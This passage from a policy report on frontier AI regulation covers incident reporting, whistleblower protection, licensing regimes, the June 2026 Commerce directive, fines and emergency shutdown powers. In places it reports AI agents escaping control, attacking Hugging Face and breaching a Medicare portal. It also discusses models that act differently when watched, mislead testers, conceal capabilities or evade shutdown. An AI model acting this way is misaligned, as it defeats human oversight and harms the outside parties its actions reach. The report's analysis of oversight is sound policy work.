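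Fear of punishment also keeps companies quiet. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that in aviation, people who promptly volunteer a report of a near miss almost always escape discipline. None of the AI texts includes similar protection. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites more than 80 occasions on which the company allegedly admitted losing control of its agents, and other developers may decide to write less down as a result. It would be reasonable to grant companies immunity for near misses in exchange for reporting them, as long as the immunity did not extend to incidents that harmed somebody else.

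The opposite worry is that a broad duty would send officials too many trivial reports. If companies had to report every escape they contained, one company could have filed more than 80 reports from testing alone. Ziosi and colleagues say that how California triages incident information is one of the choices that will shape its risk management for years, but they also want the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. A sensible rule would require a report within 72 hours when a model reaches an outsider's systems, and a periodic list of the escapes that the company contained.

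Reports are also of limited use if officials can't follow them up. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act requires incident reports to include little beyond the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and it gives the Under Secretary no power to demand documents. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including model weights and activity logs.

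Two proposals would change what triggers a report. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), a House bill introduced on 25 June would require developers to report a model's dangerous capabilities. These reports could warn the government before anything goes wrong. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* would have regulators set capability or other thresholds for the models it covers, so it could include cheap but dangerous models.

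Mandatory reporting may also change how companies train their models. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that a developer could reduce its reported escapes either by making models that don't try to escape or by inadvertently training them to try only when they aren't being watched.

Little evidence exists so far on how SB 53's reporting works in practice, and no public count of filings appears to exist. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. A count of zero would be hard to interpret because the definition of an incident excludes so much.

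### Who can speak up

SB 53 gives special protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has authority to investigate. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

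Large developers must also run an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously. They must send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. Every quarter, they must share disclosures with officers and directors, except any whom the disclosure accuses. If an employee sues for retaliation, the employee has to show that speaking up probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.

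An engineer who doesn't work on safety may not qualify for this protection. California's general labour law still protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, but much of what worries people inside AI companies is legal. Suppose a safety tester at OpenAI had wanted to tell the attorney general about the Medicare breach in August. The breach was not catastrophic, and OpenAI's silence probably did not violate SB 53, so the tester would have had to rely on the general law, perhaps by arguing that the hack itself was illegal. Telling the Australian government directly would have been riskier, because SB 53's list of protected recipients includes no foreign authority.

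Law firms disagree about whom Illinois's law protects. Latham & Watkins says it protects the same narrow group of employees, who may report to the state's emergency management agency or other authorities, while Crowell & Moring says it also covers contractors and affiliates. Crowell & Moring also says New York's law includes whistleblower protection, and New York's general labour law covers former employees and independent contractors. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and also protects contractors and former staff.

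The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the bill fails to provide "any avenue" for whistleblowers, which slightly overstates the problem. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that employees, like other members of the public, could use the bill's confidential incident-reporting channel, but that nothing in the bill would stop their employer from firing them for it. The earlier Great American AI Act draft would have protected workers across the AI industry and barred companies from making them sign those rights away.

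The omission could also weaken protection in California. The FRONTIER Act is meant to displace state rules on transparency and incident reporting, including those in SB 53. If it did, the right to report a violation of those rules would be of little use, although the protection for warnings about catastrophic danger might remain.

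## Licensing: permission before release

Frameworks, audits and incident reports all let the developer decide whether to release a model. Licensing gives that decision to the state, so the developer needs approval before release. Under a system of emergency orders, a model is lawful until officials act against it.

Whether developers can release models by default matters most when officials are slow or unsure. Suppose a government laboratory needs six months to work out whether a new model could help somebody make a virus. Under licensing, the developer must wait and lose sales, whereas if the government has only an emergency power, customers can use the model while the laboratory finishes its work.

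A state could license companies, training runs or releases. A company licence, like a bank's, allows a firm to do a certain kind of business. Regulators may hesitate to withdraw one, since that could close the whole firm. A training licence covers one large training run, but the regulator has to decide before the model exists, so it can judge only the developer's plans and security. A release licence covers one finished model, much as a drug regulator approves one medicine. The regulator can test the model, but the model may already have done harm by then. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face and broke into the Australian Medicare portal were experimental or internal, so a release licence would not have prevented either incident.

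Registration is lighter than licensing because the developer only has to notify the state about a model and doesn't need to wait for approval. EU law requires this notification for models above its compute threshold. Voluntary testing is lighter still because a company can decline it, as with CAISI's agreements. Both can become licensing in practice, registration if the authority must accept it before launch, and voluntary testing if companies expect to suffer for declining.

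### The proposals of 2023 and what became of them

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made licensing a serious topic in Washington on 16 May 2023. He told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape.

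That September, Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its leading Republican, published a short framework for legislation. An independent oversight body would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to register information about its models, test them before deployment, manage their risks and report harmful incidents.

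Markus Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, made the fullest case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is deployed, and that models spread quickly through theft, publication and imitation. They therefore wanted safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to make companies comply. Their options for securing compliance included licensing and giving a supervisor powers to enforce the standards.

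OpenAI later moved away from the idea. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could not deploy such a model without taking part and handing over what the department asked for, including the model's weights. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The bill makes only taking part a condition of release, so a developer whose model did badly in testing could still sell it. The department would also have to propose to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight.

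More recent proposals mostly give the state the power to intervene. The Senate draft of September 2026 would have let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but a model would presumably have been lawful until it was blocked. The FRONTIER Act would license the assessors but not the models.

### China's filing system and India's advisory

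China has operated the largest permission system for generative AI. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Legally this is a filing, but in practice the provider cannot open the service to the public until the regulator accepts it. Baidu, for example, had offered its chatbot Ernie Bot to a limited group since March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, after receiving approval.

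A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the assessment. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. When testers draw 1,000 of them, at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The 5 percent limit is meant to stop a company from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything.

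By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, 238 of them that year, according to the Cyberspace Administration. Another 105 applications, which ran on models that had already been filed, had registered with local offices under a lighter procedure.

These numbers show that a state can process hundreds of applications without stopping its AI industry. They are much weaker evidence about licensing for catastrophic risk, because the 31 risks mainly concern the content a model produces, such as text that violates "core socialist values", discriminates or infringes somebody's rights. A question bank can test for that with fairly little effort. Testing whether an agent can break into a hospital network takes far more time and skill, so an American licensing office could not assume that it would work at China's pace.

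India tried something similar for two weeks. On 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. The ministry acted days after Google's Gemini gave an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that a minister called unlawful. Every language model makes mistakes, so "unreliable" could have covered all of them. The advisory also did not explain how to apply for permission or how long a decision would take.

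Start-up founders protested, and on 4 March the minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the rule was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement but kept a duty to label unreliable output. India never tested whether licensing works, but the episode shows that a permission rule needs to define what it covers and how to get permission.

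### The American order of June 2026

PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a signing ceremony over fears that a similar policy would weaken America's technological edge. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* said the text was almost identical to a leaked earlier draft, except that the review period was 30 days instead of 90.

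*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that included a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

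The order places the 30 days before release to those other trusted partners, not before public release as press reports usually say, so the public might wait considerably longer. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not be covered.

Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This assurance is limited because it restricts only what officials can do under that section, not their powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company could not sue to enforce the disclaimer.

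The order drew two criticisms within days. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought that it contained the basic parts of a workable system but should have made that system mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and tried to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability. A mandatory system set out in a statute would answer both criticisms.

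### The Commerce directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everybody because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

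The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5.

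Anthropic had an interest in this result, but other researchers could check it because the models it named were available to customers. If the result is right, the government withdrew a product over an ability that anyone could get elsewhere. Officials might still have worried that a method that got past the safeguards once could be developed into something worse. They never published their reasoning, so outsiders can't judge whether they had evidence for that.

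The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for exports that would otherwise need none. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

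Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, finds several legal weaknesses in Commerce's letter. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated access over the internet as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it. One of the letter's two legal grounds was a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the letter applied to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

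On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Commerce let a set of trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Commerce acted after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also interrupted more harmless coding work.

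In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the directive had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to (S&P Global, 2026). A single department was therefore able to remove, with at most a few hours' notice, a product that had hundreds of millions of users by Anthropic's count.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

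While Anthropic's models were still offline, the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

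OpenAI agreed and started a limited preview on 26 June. Around 20 partners had access at launch, and the government had to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the strongest version did not cross the "critical" cyber threshold in its safety framework. It also objected to making this kind of access process the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

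Around the start of August, officials finished the voluntary framework that the order called for, but they did not publish it. According to Techdirt, they invited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to the White House for an overview. Techdirt also relayed reports that the framework would exclude open models, whose weights anyone can download.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it. The group wanted the rules by which the White House could review advanced models (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September it narrowed its request to a few categories, including the framework, the list of trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme. The government replied on 30 October that it would withhold all 30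 records it had found, which total 60 pages. The index of those records lists a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

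Developers could train models to pass the benchmark questions, and attackers could learn from them, so there are good reasons to keep them secret. Those reasons don't apply to the procedure. A drug company doesn't know every question a regulator will ask, but it can look up in the law what it must submit, how long the review takes and how to appeal.

### Is this licensing in practice?

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for Lawfare, calls the American arrangement a de facto licensing system. The open questions include which models the framework covers, who has seen the framework, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would affect testing by the UK's AI Security Institute.

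Adam Conner expanded his argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the government now sets the standards for new models and decides who gets early access and when the public can use them. He calls the framework "voluntary" in name only because the directive against Anthropic showed what could happen to a company that released a model without government approval.

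The events of June support much of this. For 18 days Anthropic needed an export licence to serve foreign users, which is literally licensing. OpenAI delayed a planned open launch until officials agreed to it. Both cases meet the test of the default, because the companies' newest models stayed off the general market unless permission was given.

Conner's claim that fear explains OpenAI's cooperation is harder to establish. According to Axios, OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for a month by 26 June, so it was cooperating well before the letter to Anthropic. It had also expected that it might have to stagger the release, though not that the government would approve each customer. The letter may well have made the later request harder to refuse.

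Two cases in one month also don't establish a general licensing system. There would be one if companies now routinely waited for approval, but outsiders can't tell whether they do because the framework is secret. "De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of how the government treated these models in June, and it is reasonable to suspect that the practice continued.

| System | What needs permission | Position if officials do nothing | Are the rules public? |
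|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Developing sophisticated or high-risk models | Company may not operate | Never became law |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Deployment, conditional on taking part in tests | A developer that has complied may deploy | Bill text is public |
| China's filing system | Opening a generative AI service to the public | Service stays closed | Yes |
| India's advisory, 1–15 March 2024 | Offering "unreliable" models to users | Model stays unavailable | Text was public; no procedure |
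| US Executive Order 14409 | Nothing, on paper | Developer may release | Order is public; framework is secret |
| Commerce directive, June 2026 | Access to two models by foreign nationals | Foreign nationals stay barred | No |

### The argument for requiring permission

The case for licensing starts from the premise that a frontier model could contribute to a catastrophe. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois accepted this premise when they wrote catastrophic risk into law, but they didn't conclude that models need a licence.

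The second premise is that some of this harm is irreversible. This is clearest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it then loses control of the model, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A company that serves its model over the internet can switch it off, as Anthropic did within hours, but it cannot take back what the model has already told people, such as working instructions for a pathogen.

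Another argument for licensing is that penalties after the event are too weak. A fine of $1 million means little to a company with billions in revenue, and damages for a disaster that killed thousands might exceed everything the company owned. Beyond that point, extra harm costs the company nothing, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. This argument is strong for the worst disasters but weak for ordinary cybercrime, where losses are small enough for courts to make a company pay.

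The weakest part of the argument is that it also depends on a regulator being able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one before release. Models that recognize a test can mislead the testers, and users find abilities that the testers missed. If the regulator approved a dangerous model, licensing would have delayed its release without making anyone safer, and the approval might make customers less careful.

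Licensing could help even if the tests are imperfect. An application gives the state information before release, when the developer most wants the state's cooperation and so has the strongest reason to answer questions fully. A company that must wait for approval also has a reason to fix problems early. But a rule that required disclosure and a short waiting period, after which the developer could release the model unless officials objected, would achieve much of this. The developer would not have to wait indefinitely, and officials who missed the deadline would have to justify stopping the model.

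### The arguments against

The most immediate drawback is delay. If a developer releases a new model every three months, a 30-day review takes up a third of the time that model is its newest. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. How much a delay protects the public depends on what other available models can already do. Holding back a model that can find flaws in defenders' systems gives them time for repairs only if models such as Kimi K2.7 can't find the same flaws.

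A licence could also protect the largest companies from competition. Applying costs a small firm about as much as a large one, and large firms can hire people who know the regulator. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy makes this worse, because the big developers have seen the American rules and open-source developers were largely left out. A high compute threshold would exempt most small firms, but not a new company trying to reach the frontier, which is the competitor incumbents have most reason to fear.

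The most serious objection to the present American arrangement is that it could be misused politically. Conner imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee, or that holds back one company's model while approving a competitor's because the president's family has invested in the competitor. He has no evidence that either has happened. But the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February over the company's designation as a "supply chain risk", and Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting the company. Unless the government publishes its reasons, it cannot easily rebut such speculation, even if it is false.

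A statute could reduce the danger by requiring written reasons, a deadline and quick access to a court. Anthropic itself said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Conner also accepts a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. The objection is therefore far stronger against unwritten permission than against licensing by law, although any official who can stop a product has some power to bargain over it.

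Constitutional law may also limit the choice. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Clear authority from Congress would help answer the complaint that officials have exceeded their powers, but it would not settle the speech question.

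Open-weight models pose a more practical problem for licensing. Requiring permission before release is most useful for these models, because publishing weights can't be undone. But a developer in another country can publish weights without American permission, and Americans can download them. If the American framework excludes open models, as reported, it omits the releases for which a mistake would be hardest to correct. Including them would cover only domestic models, and might push users towards foreign ones that no American official had tested.

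Finally, the state has few people who can judge a frontier model. The NSA can assess a model's hacking skills, but that assessment is a poor guide to the model's abilities in biology or to whether it will escape its developer's control. An office with too few experts can either approve models after a superficial look or let applications pile up. Officials who get blamed for disasters but not for delays will tend to delay, and in a licensing system every unanswered application keeps a model off the market.

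## Fines, liability and orders to stop a model

If developers don't need a licence, a government has to rely on what it can do after they release a model. It can fine a company for breaking a rule, and courts can make the company compensate the people it harms. Neither helps quickly if a model proves dangerous even though its developer followed every rule, so several bills would also let an official order the developer to stop the model.

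### The size of the fines

California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, according to Brookings. The Act's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones don't face this fine for failing to publish a transparency report or report an incident. New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in November, and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Governor Hochul's announcement of the law.

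The federal drafts set fines by the day. The Future of Privacy Forum lists penalties of up to $1 million a day among the changes that the Great American AI Act draft made to the approach of California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act kept daily fines, which can make a late report much more expensive. Suppose OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal had qualified as an incident under both California law and the FRONTIER Act. Under California's SB 53, a missed report would probably count as one violation, with a fine of at most $1 million however late the report was. Under the FRONTIER Act, the report would have been due on 15 August. If OpenAI had told the Under Secretary on 10 September, the day it wrote to Australia, it would have been 26 days late and faced a fine of up to $26 million.

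Under the bill text on Representative Trahan's website, the US Attorney General could sue for the fine and for a court order making the developer comply. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive the federal reports could do the same, but a federal lawsuit would block any later state case over the same violations and pause any earlier one. States could therefore act if the federal government did not sue, but a federal official who wanted to protect a company could file a weak case to stop the states from pursuing theirs.

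Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The table applies each maximum to a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, or about $137 million a day.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Who can seek or impose it | Cost to a company with $50 billion in revenue |
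|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | About 10 minutes of revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general | About 10 to 32 minutes of revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violation | $1 million per violation per day | US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general | 0.7 percent of each day's revenue |
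| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | US Attorney General | 7 percent of each day's revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act, lacking a shutdown capability | $2 million per day | Department of Homeland Security | 1.5 percent of each day's revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying a shutdown order | $20 million per day | Department of Homeland Security | 15 percent of each day's revenue |
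| EU AI Act | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | European Commission | $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue |

Fines for defying a FRONTIER Act order would take 150 days to reach the EU maximum of $1.5 billion. But a provisional order followed by a final one would last at most 135 days, so the fines for a single continuing violation would not exceed $1.35 billion unless the government renewed the order.

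A fine deters a company only if the expected fine exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $100 million by skipping a month of promised tests. A $1 million fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to pay. The EU maximum would deter it if it thought it had more than a 1 in 15 chance of paying in full. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the actual deterrent is weaker than these figures suggest.

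Anyone who wilfully violated a FRONTIER Act emergency order could also go to prison for up to ten years. That would probably deter an executive who might treat a penalty of $10 million a day as a business cost.

### The EU's first cases

The Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls these requests the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by the companies insufficient. The Office's questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

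Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organizations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

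The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't apply. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree over whether the Act covers the incidents, because they happened during tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that it intended a closed test, and that an escape does not turn it into a real-world one. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

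The exemption looks weaker for models that customers could already use. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent that attacked Hugging Face combined one of OpenAI's GPT models with a model the company had yet to release. If the GPT model was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI could hardly describe all the work as pre-release research. But the attack took place in July, before the Commission could impose fines, so a fine might have to be based on failures that continued into August.

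Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and the provider risks a fine if it refuses. For a company that earns much of its revenue in Europe, losing access to that market could cost more than the 3 percent fine.

### An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. An order could cover everyone or only certain users, purposes or means of access. For example, the Secretary could close a model to the public while letting vetted security researchers keep using it.

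1. **Preliminary decision.** The Secretary consults the Under Secretary for AI Security and decides, provisionally, that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary has no veto.
2. **Notice.** The developer gets a chance to respond and to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary can skip this step but must explain why in writing, and must offer the developer a chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards.
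3. **Provisional order.** The order takes effect as soon as the Secretary serves it, and lasts at most 45 days. It must describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them.
4. **Hearing.** The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and rule within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must share the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it.
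5. **Final order.** The Secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one after making a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.
6. **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

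The Secretary must lift an order once its conditions are met or the danger has passed. If a developer asks for an order to be lifted, the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Congress receives a copy of every order within three days. The public sees only redacted versions of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

The Secretary bears the burden of proof at the hearing, but this protects developers less than it appears to, because a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary can preside and the bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". In court, the developer must show that the order is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, a judge asks whether the Secretary considered the relevant facts and gave a rational explanation, and can uphold an order they would not have issued themselves.

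The bill also requires surprisingly little technical evidence. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment for a final order only if the department has already published methods that bear on the danger, so a Secretary who never published any would not have to prepare one. Since a provisional order requires no assessment, the simplest improvement would be to require one for every final order.

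Another weakness is that courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order follows. If the Secretary suspended a model for 45 days and then let the order lapse, the developer might never get a ruling on whether the suspension was lawful. The bill prevents the Secretary from repeating the order on the same facts, but the developer could already have lost 45 days of sales.

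There is good reason to suspend a model before a court can hear the case, because an agent that is breaking into hospitals could do more harm in the meantime, but this doesn't justify delaying judicial review for six weeks. In ordinary federal cases, a temporary restraining order issued without notice to the other side expires after 14 days unless the court extends it. Congress could allow emergency suspensions and have a judge review them within a similar period.

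According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8. A developer could sue over any other action on those grounds, even one by the president. This would make it harder to repeat the export-control directive that took Anthropic's models offline in June, although a future administration could cite another national security reason.

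### Other powers to stop a model

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, contains a similar emergency power, although Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* calls the FRONTIER Act's version "a unique provision". Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide when to slow down, suspend or shut off a model, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) lists the possible triggers: a model that conceals its capabilities or evades shutdown orders, a loss of control, or conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

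These triggers are easier to prove than an imminent catastrophic risk because most of them are events that have already happened. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified as a loss of control. To act under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have had to predict that the same models might contribute to a much larger disaster. But acting on a prediction lets the government step in before anyone dies, for example before a model helps someone release a virus.

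The bill would generally cover companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI and models developed with at least $100 million worth of computing power. Roll Call reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would write detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents count. Those rules would therefore determine much of what an official would need to show before issuing an order.

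The bill's requirement that developers build a shutdown switch may prove more useful than the power to order its use. A company can't obey a shutdown order quickly if it doesn't know where all its agents are running, and OpenAI learned about the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself. The requirement would make developers find a way to track their agents before an emergency.

California's vetoed SB 1047 contained a similar duty, but no official could have ordered a shutdown without going to court. The developer would have written down the conditions for a full shutdown in its own safety protocol, and the state attorney general could have sued if the developer broke the law.

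The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act outline would apply when a model poses "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The word "immediate" suggests a narrower power than the FRONTIER Act's, which also covers "present" risks. The sponsors are still consulting experts on the bill text, which will have to specify who decides and what they must prove. The outline also calls for civil penalties and due process for companies.

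The draft by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would act earlier, by letting the government block the release of a model it considered unsafe. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan adds that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to run them because those scientists have experience with nuclear and biological weapons. By the end of September, Cruz was saying that his committee could take up the bill only after the November election, according to Everett and Gold.

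| Text | What triggers the power | Who decides | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary must show "adequate evidence" at a hearing |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, evasion of shutdown, or serious harm | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary determines that a trigger has occurred |
| SAFE AI Act outline | "Serious and immediate danger" | For the bill text to settle | Sponsors promise due process |
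| Senate draft | Government judges a model unsafe | Federal government, with a challenge in court | Under negotiation; company must show reasonable precautions if asked |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Conditions in the developer's own protocol | Developer | State attorney general, if the case went to court |
| EU AI Act | Commission finds a measure necessary and appropriate | European Commission | Commission must justify its decision if the provider goes to court |

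### Weights that are already public

None of these powers can undo the publication of a model's weights, because a kill switch works only on computers that the developer controls or can reach. SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown reflected this limit, covering only models and modified versions under the developer's control.

A FRONTIER Act order would apply to versions of a model made by changing its weights, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. A company therefore couldn't evade a suspension by renaming the model or quickly distilling it into a new one. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. A stranger who had downloaded the weights could keep using them, and the bill doesn't require the developer to try to get them back.

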